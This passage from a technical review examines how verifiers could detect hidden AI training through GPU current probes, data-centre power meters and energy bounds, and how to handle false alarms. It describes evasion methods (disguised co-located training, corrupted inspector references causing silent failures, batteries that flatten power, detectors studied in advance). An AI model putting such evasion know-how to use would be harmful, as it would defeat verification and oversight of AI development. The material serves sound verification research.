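Kimpson tested the second procedure with the same type of probe and GPU. The recordings total 23.4 hours, and all the AI work in them used one language model with 168 million weights. The declared work was decode, prefill and idling. The prohibited work was training, either undisguised or with one of five disguises: alternating with inference, running at the same time as inference (co-location), irregular timing, padding, and a lowered power limit.

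The detector is an isolation forest, which learns only from declared work. It describes each five-second window with 25 numbers and builds 500 trees that split the reference windows at random. One split might separate the windows in which more than 30% of the signal is below 200 Hz from the rest. An unusual window ends up alone after a few splits, while a typical one needs many. The score is

s = 2^(−h/c)

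where h is the average number of splits needed to isolate the window and c is a constant that depends on the number of reference windows in each tree. With the software's default settings, c is about 10.2, so a window that needs 14 splits scores 0.39 and one that needs only 6 scores 0.67.

Kimpson scored 340 other windows of declared work, half decode and half idle, and set the threshold at 0.629, the value that 5% of them exceeded. The check flagged every window of co-located training and at least 99.9% of the windows for each of the other disguises. Kimpson obtained most of these results while still developing the method, so the continuous test on a separate day is the better evidence.

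In that test, a new five-second window began every second. An alarm started when at least three of five consecutive windows were flagged and ended after five consecutive unflagged windows. If each window had an independent 5% chance of a false flag, the chance of at least three in five would be 0.12%. Overlapping windows are not independent, so the actual reduction in false alarms is smaller.

The test day included 188 complete training episodes, each lasting between 5 seconds and 4 minutes, which alternated with declared inference. The monitor detected all of them. An alarm was already on when 47 of them began, presumably from the previous episode, so the median detection delay of 3 seconds is calculated from the other 141. Every variant of the alarm rule from two in three windows to five in five also detected all the episodes.

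The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours. It generated text for only 28.5 minutes. The monitor raised no false alarms in that time, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 6.3 an hour. The test day included no declared prefill.

The margin between permitted and prohibited work was also small. The hardest run to detect had training and inference running together, with neither program slowed down, and its lowest score was 0.658. The threshold rose as high as 0.641 when the two recordings used to set it were resampled, so slightly different recordings of permitted work could have left almost no gap.

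An alarm from this monitor means only that the GPU ran something undeclared. The alarm was on 99.8% of the time that the GPU did undeclared non-AI work, and it responded the same way to training that discarded every update and so never changed the model. A verifier would have to investigate further before accusing anyone of training.

Kimpson also trained a classifier on labelled examples from the same GPU. It detected all 188 episodes too, but raised three false alarms during the 28.5 minutes of decode, which is too short a period to show which method raises fewer in the long run.

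Classifiers that had learned from other recordings did worse. Kimpson rebuilt two classifiers from Gargiulo and Kulp's published data. The one that hadn't seen examples of disguises missed every window of the hardest co-location run, while the one that had seen them caught every one but also flagged every window of declared prefill as training. Differences in recording equipment may explain part of this, because Kimpson's version was only 91% accurate on Gargiulo and Kulp's own recordings, compared with 97% for theirs.

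### Incomplete and corrupt references

The signature check's reference consists of two sets of recordings, one to train the forest and one to determine the threshold. Kimpson tested the effect of changing each set.

| The forest learns from | The threshold comes from | Hidden training flagged | Alarms on declared work | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, prefill, idle | Decode, idle | 100% of co-location | One in 8.8 hours | None |
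| Decode | Decode | 100% of co-location | On for 99.97% of idle time | Loud |
| Decode | Decode, idle | None of co-location | None | Silent |
| Decode, prefill, idle | Decode, idle, 5% training | None of the hardest co-location run | None | Silent |
| Decode, prefill, idle, 7% training | Decode, idle | None of a full fine-tuning run | None | Silent |

In the second row, the inspectors forgot to record the idle GPU. The monitor therefore flags idling as undeclared work and raises the alarm almost constantly. This makes it useless, but the verifier can tell that something is wrong.

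In the third row, the inspectors included idling when they set the threshold but not when they trained the forest, so the forest gives idle windows high anomaly scores. Idle windows make up half of the windows used to set the threshold, which is the score that only 5% of those windows exceed. Including them raises it from 0.569 to 0.786, above the score of every co-located training window. The monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms, so a verifier would see nothing unusual. Leaving a declared workload out of only one part of the reference can therefore be worse than leaving it out of both.

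The last two rows simulate an operator who trains while the inspectors record. Training in the second set raises the threshold, as idling did. Adding 18 training windows, or 90 seconds, to the 340 windows of declared work hid the hardest co-location run. If the training gets into the first set instead, the forest learns to treat it as normal. Both changes reduce how much declared work is flagged, so neither causes alarms that would reveal the problem.

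A verifier can expose a silent failure with a positive control, by running known training and checking that the monitor flags it. The complete monitor flagged 100% of undisguised training, while the monitor in the third row flagged 0.17%, so a single control would have revealed the fault.

The same control would not have revealed the fault in the fourth row. That monitor still flagged over 99% of undisguised training, because such training scores well above even the raised threshold. The co-location run is closer to declared work, and its scores had fallen below the threshold. The monitor in the last row missed full fine-tuning but still flagged all of a LoRA run, so it would have appeared to work in a control that used only LoRA.

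Kimpson concludes that controls should resemble declared work as closely as the hidden training they represent does. This is difficult because the verifier does not know how the operator will disguise the training. It is safer to ensure that no training takes place while inspectors record the reference. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors may struggle to tell whether the code they see is the code that is running.

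### Signatures on different days

A monitor also needs a reference that stays valid. According to *ShadowScope* (2025), a paper on checking the integrity of GPU computations, existing methods that compare side-channel signals with a single reference are fragile and very sensitive to interference.

Kimpson examined this by making small references, each from ten windows spread over about four minutes of a single decode run. On average, each reference flagged 29% of the decode windows from other days, although the GPU was doing the same declared work, and 11% of the remaining windows from its own run. Some of the false alarms on other days therefore occur because ten windows are too few to represent the normal variation even within one session. The rest are probably due to differences between sessions, whose cause Kimpson does not identify.

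The complete reference covered several days and was much more stable. With it, the monitor flagged only 5 of 850 windows across five decode runs, each the first in its run. However, three of those runs were part of the reference. Idling varied more, and the monitor flagged 9% of idle windows on the day that set the threshold but only 0.1% on the day before. Inspectors should therefore record each workload in several sessions on different days, and may want to ignore the first few seconds after a program starts.

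### Larger systems and better-informed operators

Kimpson tested one GPU running one small model, and neither current-probe study covers a job spread over many GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari tested disguised training on up to eight GPUs and detected at least 99.6% of it. They attribute this partly to the distinctive data traffic between the chips. A current probe does not measure that traffic directly, so the result may not apply to current probes.

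The declared work would also be more varied in practice. A company that serves dozens of models would have to let inspectors record all of them, and each kind of work added to the reference makes it more likely that hidden training will resemble something in it. Kimpson did not test how the reference would grow or how much the recordings would cost.

None of the disguises in Kimpson's study were tailored to the detector, and none used diluted LoRA, which was the hardest to detect in both of the other studies. Its near-perfect detection rates therefore do not show that a signature check is more robust than a classifier. Rahman and Tajdari treat the case where the operator has studied the classifier as a disaster scenario. The LessWrong post *whitebox evasion is the baseline for gpu workload* argues that this case is the baseline, because countries that distrust each other would both insist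 on inspecting the detector before agreeing to use it. That argument is convincing for an international agreement, so the detection rates for tailored disguises are more relevant.

Even a current that matches the declaration does not show how much work the GPU did. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* raises the possibility that an operator could finish the declared work in fewer GPU-hours while preserving its signature, leaving time for undeclared work. Total energy use sets only a loose limit on this hidden work. For an A100, Kimpson and colleagues calculate that a perfect power meter could, in the worst case, fail to rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the GPU can do at full speed in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster format. The limit falls to 5.9% in the most restricted case they considered, where one of the conditions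 is that the verifier can re-run the declared work under the same operating conditions.

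## What a data centre's power meter can and cannot show

A meter on a data centre's power feed cannot check individual GPUs, but a verifier could install it somewhere the operator does not control and use it to look for signs of a large training run in how the power rises and falls. That pattern gives little information about the run's size. The verifier could also use the total energy to estimate how much computation the chips did, though this would reveal little about what they were doing.

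### The rhythm of a large training run

Training a large model takes thousands of GPUs working in sync. In each training step, every GPU processes its own share of the text, which takes a lot of power. The GPUs then exchange their results so that they all update the model in the same way, and they draw less power during the exchange. If a step takes about a second, the site's power rises and falls about once a second, which produces a peak near 1 Hz in its spectrum.

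In *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, Ko and Zhu (2025) modelled the power swings of AI training to study their effect on the electricity grid. In their model, a training run goes through 0.5 to 1.5 cycles a second. The high-power phase takes up 55–80% of each cycle, and power drops by about 30% for the rest. They based these values on published measurements, but had no public data from the newest data centres.

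The training cycle is much easier to see at a large site than on one card. A single A100 has no other GPUs to wait for, and Kimpson and colleagues found that the cycle changed its power by only about 0.4%. When the power of 10,000 GPUs rises and falls together, the total swing is 10,000 times one GPU's, whereas independent fluctuations partly cancel and add up to only about 100 times one GPU's.

Measurements from at least one site show that the cycle can reach the grid. Mishra, Delaree and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Data Center Dynamics Shift*, analysed grid-side recordings of a 100-megawatt AI training load served by Dominion Energy, an American utility. The load's main cycle was slower than 1 Hz, and its spectrum changed abruptly every few days. On one day in July, for example, components at 0.4 and 0.8 Hz disappeared. Cheerla and Yogarathnam (2026) report in *Which Data-Center Load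 Models Can Be Trusted?* that a cycle of about 0.4 Hz in Dominion's yearlong record at first looked like a grid stability problem.

### Following a frequency that wanders

The frequency also changes within a run, because every step waits for the slowest GPU. Kimpson and colleagues cite studies in which overheated GPUs, busy processors and congested network links slowed training by tens of per cent, for tens of seconds to hours. Changes in temperature shift the speed by another 1–2% over a day.

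This makes it hard to find the cycle by looking for one sharp peak. A five-minute recording can separate frequencies 1/300 Hz apart. If the cycle's frequency varies over a 0.1 Hz range in that time, its power spreads over about 30 of these frequencies, so no single one stands out.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson and colleagues instead follow the cycle with the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the best path through a series of noisy observations. Researchers already use it to follow drifting tones in sonar recordings and gravitational-wave data. The method has five steps:

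1. **Cut the recording into frames.** Each frame lasts 16 seconds and overlaps the next by half, so five minutes gives 36 frames.
2. **Compute the spectrum of each frame.** The frequencies are 1/16 Hz apart, and 23 of them lie in the search range of 0.3 to 1.7 Hz.
3. **Calculate the contrast.** This is the natural logarithm of the power at each frequency divided by the median power in that frame's search range.
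4. **Find the best path.** A path chooses one frequency in each frame. Its score is V = (sum of the contrasts − number of frequency steps moved) / number of frames.
5. **Compare the best score with a threshold.**

In an example with three frames and two neighbouring frequencies, the first frequency has contrasts of 2.0, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second has 0.3, 2.1 and 1.9. A path that stays on the first frequency scores 0.77, and one that stays on the second scores 1.43. A path that moves from the first to the second after one frame incurs a penalty of 1 but still has the highest score, (2.0 + 2.1 + 1.9 − 1)/3 = 1.67.

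There are about 10⁴⁹ possible paths through 36 frames. The algorithm avoids trying them all by keeping only the best path to each frequency in a frame, then extending these paths to the next frame.

Inference also produces a best path, but usually a poor one. A chatbot's servers keep adding and removing requests, so in the researchers' model the power fluctuates without a steady rhythm. In one simulated example, inference scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91.

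### Detection rates and the meter they require

All of the detection rates come from simulated power traces. Kimpson and colleagues added the wandering frequency to Ko and Zhu's training model and wrote their own inference model. One main workload accounted for 90% of the simulated site's peak AI power, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. The task was to determine whether the main workload was training or the declared inference.

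They simulated 200 five-minute recordings each of training and inference, and chose a threshold that at most two of the inference recordings exceeded, for a false-positive rate of 1%. The tracker detected every training recording when the frequency wandered by up to 0.4 Hz (one standard deviation), and 96% at 1.5 Hz, the largest wander they tried. A test for a peak at a fixed frequency detected 98% with no wander, but only 59% at 0.1 Hz and 23% at 0.4 Hz. The 1% false-positive estimate is based on just two recordings, so the true rate could easily be 2% or 3%, even if the simulation is accurate.

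An ordinary meter will do if it takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. The detection rate fell to about a third when the simulated meter took only one reading a second or averaged each reading over a full second. Server management controllers that report once a second are therefore too slow. The grid instruments in Mishra and colleagues' study took 30 readings a second, which is more than enough.

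The figure of two readings a second assumes a meter with no anti-aliasing filter. At that rate, aliasing shifts cycles faster than 1 Hz to lower frequencies that are still in the search range, so the tracker can detect them. A sharp filter would remove these cycles, so a meter with one would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole range.

If the wiring and power supplies between the chips and the meter suppressed at least 90% of the signal around 1.0–1.2 Hz, the detection rate fell to 45–63%. Suppressing half of it made almost no difference.

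Less frequent readings might reveal a training run spread over several sites. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) uses one reading a second to calculate an index of how closely the power at different substations moves together. For three substations with a correlation of ρ between each pair, the index is (1 + 2ρ)/3, which rises from 1/3 when the sites are independent to 1 when they are perfectly correlated. The method worked on a grid simulator with three AI data centres. But it is designed to detect synchronised episodes that last 10 to 30 seconds, far longer than the pauses in Ko and Zhu's model, so it may not detect ordinary training steps.

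### Disguised training

Kimpson and colleagues tested eight types of disguise at 46 settings in total, and the tracker detected at least 95% of the recordings at 43 of those settings. The table shows the three exceptions, combining the two that used irregular timing, and a stronger variant they tested separately.

| Disguise | Five-minute windows hidden | Runs caught within a day | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
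| Irregular timing | 12–24% | Not tested | 159–375% more time |
| Extreme variation of the work per step | 55% | 100% | 267% more computation |
| The same, stronger variant | 73% | 87% | 93% more computation |

Varying the work per step does not slow the GPUs down, but the model learns less from the same amount of computation. An operator who used the stronger variant would need almost twice as much computation to get an equally good model. The researchers measured this with a language model of only 30 million weights, and tuning the training settings reduced the extra computation to 81%. They do not know whether the increase would be similar for a frontier model, which is thousands of times larger.

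The tracker can fail to detect training in most five-minute windows and still catch most runs, because a large training run lasts for days or months. A day has 288 windows, so a verifier has many chances to detect a run, but a 1% false-positive rate per window would produce about three false alarms a day at a compliant site. The researchers therefore combine the evidence from all the windows before raising an alarm.

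For each window, they calculate p, roughly the share of 5,000 simulated inference windows that score at least as high. They convert this into a factor

e = 1/(2√p)

and multiply the factors together as the day goes on. An unremarkable window with p = 0.5 has a factor of 0.71, which lowers the product. A window with p = 0.01 has a factor of 5. An alarm starts when the product exceeds 1,000, so two windows that both score higher than all 5,000 inference windows are enough, at about 35 each.

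This rule should flag at most 0.1% of compliant sites, however long the verifier watches. In the simulation, it flagged 3 of 2,000 compliant days, which is consistent with that rate. It caught 44% of the runs with the stronger disguise within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Watching for longer would hardly help with the rest, because 25 of the 26 runs it missed (out of 200) produced no evidence that would build up over time.

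The guarantee holds only if the windows are independent when the site is compliant. But a real site could run the same unusual but permitted job for a week, and its false alarms would then come in clusters. Mishra and colleagues also warn that fixed thresholds cause many false alarms when the normal spectrum keeps changing. They developed software that divides a recording into periods with similar spectra, which could help a verifier set a separate threshold for each kind of period. The software correctly marked the start and end of five bursts of activity in a three-hour recording of the Dominion training load. However, it works only on completed recordings.

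### Other loads with the same rhythm

The tracker detects any regular cycle, whatever causes it. To see how much this matters, Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that train no model, including a non-AI program with a similar cycle, inference requests that arrive at regular intervals, and a GPU's own power controller. They tested these loads on three classifiers more elaborate than the tracker, two of which used its score among other measurements. Each classifier labelled at least 97% of every load's recordings as training.

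Faster readings would not solve this, because no detector can distinguish two loads with the same power trace. Some of these loads could occur at a compliant site. For instance, a company that tests a finished model on a large set of questions may run many similar batches in a row.

The power controller's signal is particularly hard to separate from that of training. On a real A100, the controller produced a component between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz whenever the load varied. A verifier who ignored that range would also miss the 0.4 Hz component of the training load at Dominion. However, the controllers of different cards should not be synchronised, so their combined signal should be weak compared with training at a large site.

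Electrical equipment may add cycles of its own. Mishra and colleagues also recorded the voltage at a data centre that was not an AI training site, and regularly repeating dips produced lines 1 Hz apart in its spectrum. They did not measure power there, so it is unclear whether the tracker would have flagged the site.

Monitoring is even harder at a site that is allowed to do some training. The tracker would detect the permitted run's cycle but could not show whether a second, larger run was hidden behind it.

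### How far the simulations can be trusted

Unlike Kimpson's monitor for a single GPU, the tracker has not been tested on recordings of a real data centre. The Dominion measurements support the training half of the simulation because they show a slow, regular cycle that changes over time. However, a 0.4 Hz cycle is slower than any that Ko and Zhu's training model produces, though it is within the tracker's search range.

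The inference half of the model has much weaker support, because Kimpson and colleagues chose the size of its fluctuations without checking them against measurements. They tried to make inference noisy, which should make detection harder. But they also used this model to set the threshold, so if real inference is more regular than they assumed, the false-positive rate will be higher than 1%. A verifier would have to set the threshold from recordings made at the actual site while no training is running.

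This lack of measurements is common in research on data-centre power. Cheerla and Yogarathnam reviewed models of how data centres behave on the grid and found some evidence for 33 pairings of a model type with an electrical effect. For 25 of these, the evidence included no electrical measurements.

Energy storage could defeat the method completely, because a large enough battery between the chips and the meter would flatten the power the meter measures. The simulations do not include a battery. Operators may install one for innocent reasons, such as meeting a utility's limits on power swings. According to Cheerla and Yogarathnam, the American utility Southern Company limits a site's swings to 10 megawatts at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 Hz. A 30% drop in power at a 100-megawatt training site would be a swing of 30 megawatts, so the operator would probably have to smooth it.

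The verifier could respond by placing the meter between the battery and the chips. A meter on the battery would also work, because the battery has to charge and discharge in time with the training steps. If the batteries are inside the racks, though, the verifier needs many meters.

### A limit on hidden computation

The second question matters for any agreement that limits the amount of computation. A 2023 US executive order, for example, temporarily required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications). Every operation uses energy, so power meter readings should give an upper limit on how many took place.

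In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues derive this limit for one GPU. They assume that the meter is perfect, the operator did the declared work, and the verifier can check which number format the work used. The verifier still does not know exactly how much energy each operation took, because this depends on the data, the memory traffic and the supply voltage. The GPU's overhead, the power it draws apart from computation, is also uncertain.

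The unit is the declared capacity, C, which is the number of operations that the GPU could do in the whole period at top speed in the declared format. The declared work uses a share h of it. The measured energy looks honest as long as it does not exceed the highest amount that the declared work and the overhead could have used. If they actually used the lowest amount, the difference could have powered hidden work:

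spare energy = (r_high − r_low)hC + ΔP₀T

Here r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest energy per declared operation, ΔP₀ is the width of the range of possible overhead power, and T is the length of the period. Dividing by C and by r_hidden, the lowest energy that a hidden operation can take, gives the first limit on hidden work:

energy limit = sh + b

where s = (r_high − r_low)/r_hidden and b = ΔP₀T/(r_hidden C). So s describes the uncertainty about the declared work, and b the uncertainty about the overhead.

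Hidden work also takes time. The declared work occupies at least a share h of the period. If the hidden work uses a number format in which the chip is g times as fast, the second limit is

time limit = g(1 − h)

More declared work raises the energy limit, because there is more uncertain energy, but lowers the time limit. The worst case for the verifier is where the two are equal, at h = (g − b)/(s + g). Substituting this into either limit gives

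bound = g(s + b)/(s + g)

### The bound for an A100

Kimpson and colleagues measured the energy terms on an A100 and took its top speeds from NVIDIA's specifications. A picojoule (pJ) is a trillionth of a joule.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Energy per declared operation, 16-bit numbers | 1.10 to 2.19 pJ |
| Lowest energy per hidden operation, 8-bit numbers | 0.51 pJ |
| Width of the overhead range | 41.2 watts |
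| Top speed with 16-bit numbers | 312 trillion operations a second |
| Top speed with 8-bit numbers | 624 trillion operations a second |

The declared range comes from running the same matrix multiplication on different data, since some data makes more bits flip and so uses more energy. To measure the lowest energy of a hidden operation, the researchers added increasing amounts of 8-bit work to a fixed 10-second period and calculated how much energy each extra operation added. The overhead range covers the idle states described earlier, from a cold card to one that has just finished heavy work, and is widened by 5% at each end to allow for meter error.

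These values give s = 1.09/0.51 = 2.14, b = 41.2/(0.51 × 312) = 0.26 and g = 624/312 = 2, so

bound = 2 × (2.14 + 0.26)/(2.14 + 2) = 1.16

The worst case occurs when the declared work uses 42% of capacity. The GPU then does 1,310 trillion declared operations in 10 seconds, and their energy is uncertain by about 1,430 joules. The overhead adds another 412 joules. Together, these could power about 3,600 trillion hidden operations at 0.51 picojoules each, which is 1.16 times the 3,120 trillion that the GPU could do in the declared format in the same time.

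This is an upper bound, and real hidden work may not reach it. The calculation assumes that the declared work, the overhead and the hidden work all use as little energy as possible at the same time, and that the chip always runs at its published top speed. With the speeds the researchers achieved, the bound would be 0.91.

To test how much hidden work would really fit, they constructed a schedule on another A100 with hidden work equal to 0.41 of declared capacity, and its energy use still passed as honest. The formula gives a limit of 0.72 for that amount of declared work. By these measurements, a power meter alone leaves room for hidden work of at least 0.41 and at most 1.16 of declared capacity in the worst case. Even 0.41 is too much for a verifier who wants to rule out a large training run.

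### What would narrow the bound

Knowing more about the declared work reduces s, and knowing more about the overhead reduces b. A higher minimum energy for hidden work reduces both. Each row of the table adds a condition to those above it.

| Added condition | Bound |
|---|---|
| The verifier checks the declared number format | 1.16 |
| The verifier observes the clock speed and memory use | Not calculated |
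| The verifier re-runs the declared work and measures its energy | 0.34 |
| Hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as a measured AI workload | 0.071 |
| The GPU was in use throughout, so its overhead was never that of a cold card | 0.059 |

The second condition has no figure of its own, but the later figures depend on it. A chip's voltage normally changes with its clock speed, which could change the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5. If the verifier re-runs the work without knowing the original clock speed, the bound stays near 1. Kimpson and colleagues suggest measuring the clock speed with an antenna beside the rack, but say no method is ready for use.

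The bound of 0.34 also assumes that the verifier's measurement is within 0.05 picojoules per operation of the operator's true value. Three other A100s agreed with the first to within 2–3%, which supports the assumption for identical cards. If the verifier used a different type of chip and its measurement was off by 0.2 picojoules, the bound would be about 0.54.

The largest remaining reduction, from 0.34 to 0.071, depends on an assumption about how much energy hidden work would use. The 0.51-picojoule minimum is for multiplying zeros, which is useless to the operator. The researchers therefore measured part of a real language model on real text, and the most efficient version used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation. This seems a more realistic figure for hidden AI work, but they tested only two versions, and other useful work could take less energy.

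A verifier might instead assume that the hidden work uses 16-bit numbers, as the researchers think training a frontier model would. This assumption lowers the bound from 1.16 to 0.66. If the verifier also re-runs the declared work under the conditions above, the assumption lowers the bound from 0.34 to 0.23.

About 70% of the 0.059 bound comes from uncertainty about the overhead. A trusted sensor that measured the overhead directly could reduce the bound to 0.030. The researchers used the card's own energy counter. An ordinary external meter would probably increase the bound, because it also measures cooling and power-supply losses. Another 10 watts of uncertainty per GPU would raise the bound from 0.059 to about 0.071.

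The researchers have no version of the bound for a whole site, where the operator can choose how to divide the declared work among the GPUs. As a rough illustration, suppose the single-card figures applied to each of 100,000 A100s. At full speed in the declared format, they would take 37 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. Hidden work could reach that total in 32 days at the bound of 1.16, in about three months at the demonstrated 0.41, and in about 21 months at 0.059.

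## False alarms and how to respond to them

Most of the monitors described so far were tested on a few machines for a few hours or days. A monitor that did well in such a test can still produce more alarms in a large data centre than anyone could investigate.

### The arithmetic of a large fleet

A monitor that checks each GPU every five seconds performs 17,280 checks per GPU per day, or 172.8 million for 10,000 GPUs. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would raise about 172,800 false alarms a day if every GPU did only permitted work.

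Requiring several flagged windows before raising an alarm reduces the number of false alarms. Kimpson's monitor, which requires three flagged windows out of five, raised one alarm in 8.35 hours of idling. At that rate, 10,000 idle GPUs would still raise about 28,700 alarms a day. If each alarm took ten minutes to check, the operator would need about 600 people working eight-hour shifts.

The true number could be very different, because a single alarm gives only a rough estimate of the rate. Based on one alarm in 8.35 hours, the 90% interval is about 1,500 to 136,000 alarms a day across the fleet.

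A test with no false alarms gives only an upper limit on the false-alarm rate. If each observation has a probability p of a false alarm, the chance of seeing none in n observations is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is the upper limit at 95% confidence. Drug regulators use this "rule of three" for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. For a monitor that runs continuously, no alarms in t hours means a rate of at most about 3/t per hour. Kimpson's 28.5 minutes of text generation without an alarm therefore limit the rate only to 6.3 an hour. At that rate, 10,000 GPUs would produce 1.5 million alarms a day.

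An operator who has 10,000 GPUs and can investigate ten false alarms a day needs a rate below one per 24,000 GPU-hours. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence takes 72,000 GPU-hours without a false alarm, for example 100 GPUs for 30 days. Even then, a test in January may be a poor guide to the false alarm rate during a heatwave.

### Why most flagged machines are untampered

The rarity of tampering makes the problem worse. If b is the share of machines that someone has tampered with, D the detection rate and F the false-positive rate, the probability that a flagged machine is a tampered one is

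bD / (bD + (1 − b)F)

If one machine in a fleet of 10,000 has been tampered with, a test with a detection rate of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1% will probably flag that machine, along with about 100 others. The probability that a flagged machine has been tampered with is therefore 0.98%.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, used the same numbers for a medical test, then applied the argument to software that looks for intruders in computer logs. In the paper's example, a small network produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson expected staff to start ignoring the alarms if most were false, and mentioned old security lore that the best time to get past a burglar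 alarm is during the day, when the guards are used to false alarms. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, re-examined the argument and concluded that the problem remains, partly because people still do not appreciate how low the false-alarm rate has to be.

Nobody knows the true share of tampered servers, so one in 10,000 is only an illustration. Other evidence about a machine can matter more than the test. If investigators have reason to think someone tampered with one in ten servers in a particular shipment, a flagged server from that shipment has a 92% chance of being tampered with.

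### Innocent causes and how to recognise them

| Cause | Pattern it leaves | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Follows the weather, the cooling system or the position in the rack; neighbours change too | Repeat at the temperature of the reference |
| Load | Starts and stops with a job | Repeat while idle, then with a fixed program |
| Fan speed | Changes in sound, current and radio reflections, often after a rise in temperature | Repeat with the fans at a fixed speed |
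| Ageing | Slow drift over months, usually in one direction | Compare with machines of the same age |
| Part replacement | One lasting step at the time of the repair | Compare with other machines that received the same part |
| Firmware or driver update | A step on every updated machine | Restore the old version on one machine |
| New software | A new pattern while the program runs, on every machine that runs it | Run the program on a trusted machine |
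| Sensor drift | One sensor changes and the others on the machine do not | Swap the sensor or measure a known load |
| Hardware fault | One machine differs from its past and its neighbours | Open the machine |

If a reading returns to normal when the machine's load and temperature do, that suggests a false alarm, because an added part would normally leave a lasting difference. In the server that Staat and colleagues monitored by radio, the signal jumped when the power-supply fans started and again when the main fans started. It was fairly stable within each state, and moved back towards its earlier value when the server returned to idle after heavy load.

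Software updates can change a reading without changing the hardware or its workload. Yang and colleagues found that on many NVIDIA cards, drivers released before March 2023 reported power averaged over the past second. Driver version 530 shortened this to a tenth of a second, and later versions went back to one second but offered the faster reading as a separate option. The default reading would have become much more variable after one update and smoother after the next, while an external meter would have shown no change.

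Hardware faults are the hardest of these causes to separate from tampering, because a fault is also an unexpected physical change in one machine. Richart, Paolini and colleagues (2026), in *Green500*, describe a Swiss university cluster, with four H100 GPUs per server, that performed worse than expected. They ran the same calculation 40 times on each server, once with pauses for cooling and once without. Healthy servers sustained 189 trillion operations a second, but several others slowed down after two or three runs without pauses. The cause was defective thermal pads, which carry heat away from the GPU. After the vendor replaced them, all but one of the servers performed normally, and that one had developed its problem only during the second round of tests.

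Someone who removed a heat sink and refitted it badly could have caused the same slowdown. The measurements showed which servers to open, but not whether the cause was innocent.

The table's patterns can also mislead. A change that coincides with a work order may not be harmless, because an intruder may act during a scheduled repair.

### When a second test helps

If only 1% of flagged machines have been tampered with, a second test with the same error rates can raise that share to about 50%. The table starts with a million machines.

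| | Tampered | Untampered | Tampered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged once | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Flagged twice, independent errors | 98 | 100 | 50% |
| Flagged twice, correlated errors | 98 | about 4,850 | 2% |

The 50% figure assumes that an untampered machine flagged by one test is no more likely than any other to fail the next. This assumption is false when the alarms share a cause. On a hot afternoon, a chip leaks more current, the fans speed up and the metal case expands slightly. A current probe, a microphone and a radio monitor could then all flag the same untampered server, and three alarms would be little better evidence of tampering than one.

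Medicine has good data on how often false positives recur when a test is repeated. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, analysed repeated stool tests for bowel cancer in 1,299 people who did not have it. The first test was positive for 129 people, and the second was positive again for 63 of them. If the errors had been independent, about 11 would have tested positive again. The correlation between the errors was 0.48.

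If two tests have the same false-positive rate F and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of untampered machines that both tests flag is

F² + ρF(1 − F)

With F = 1% and ρ = 0.48, this is 0.485%, almost 50 times the figure for independent errors. The last row of the table uses this value and assumes that the correlation affects only untampered machines. The correlation could be higher or lower for hardware tests than for stool tests, but an owner should not assume that it is zero.

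Owners can measure the correlation between two tests' false alarms by running both tests on machines they have good reason to trust. If the tests are independent and each has a false-positive rate of 1%, both would raise a false alarm in about one of 10,000 trials. If both do so in 48 trials, their errors are strongly linked. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* describes a similar check, which compares the results of repeated tests with those of a definitive one.

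To make the errors more independent, *Bayesian updating and sequential testing*, also about medical screening, recommends following a positive result with a different kind of test where possible, and otherwise repeating the same test at another time. For a server, this could mean following an alarm from a radio measurement with an impedance measurement of the unpowered board once it has cooled. The load, the fans and the heat of operation cannot affect that measurement, although ageing and replaced parts still can.

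Requiring both tests to flag a machine also lowers the detection rate. Two independent tests that each detect 99% of tampered machines will both flag 98% of them, but if one detects 70% and the other 60%, both will flag only 42%. Accepting a flag from either would raise detection to 88%, with roughly double the false-positive rate of a single test. It therefore makes sense to take a quick second look when either test flags a machine, but to require both flags before doing anything disruptive.

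### Persistence rules

Waiting for several flagged windows before raising an alarm also combines tests, and it too reduces false alarms less when errors are correlated. With a false-positive rate of 0.1% and independent errors, three flags in five separate windows would occur about once a day in a fleet of 10,000 GPUs. Kimpson's monitor also flagged 0.1% of idle windows, but its alarm rate corresponds to 28,700 alarms a day in a fleet of that size, or at least 1,500 at the low end of the interval.

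False flags therefore seem to come in clusters, partly because the windows overlap and one brief disturbance affects several in a row. Changing the rule does not necessarily solve this, since the other versions Kimpson tried raised up to four alarms during the same idle hours.

A persistence rule works best if its waiting period is longer than the harmless disturbances. A rule that waits 25 seconds can filter out a burst of electrical noise, but not the effects of a hot afternoon. An owner looking for a part that someone has soldered to a board can wait for flags on three different days, because the part will still be there. But that rule would miss a probe that someone inserts for ten minutes, or a short unauthorised program.

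### References that cover several conditions

A reference recorded at one temperature and load will cause false alarms at others. The simplest remedy is to record under many conditions and treat all of them as normal, but this widens the range of normal readings and makes tampering easier to miss. When Shaygan Tabar and colleagues raised their threshold to allow for a running fan, a monitor with random settings missed 77% of the needles.

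A better option is to predict the normal reading from the conditions at the time. For example, an idle chip might draw 70 watts at 40 °C and 80 watts at 60 °C, within 1 watt either way. A fixed range of 69 to 81 watts would cover both temperatures, but an extra 5 watts at 40 °C would go undetected. Comparing the reading with the 70 watts predicted for that temperature would easily reveal the increase.

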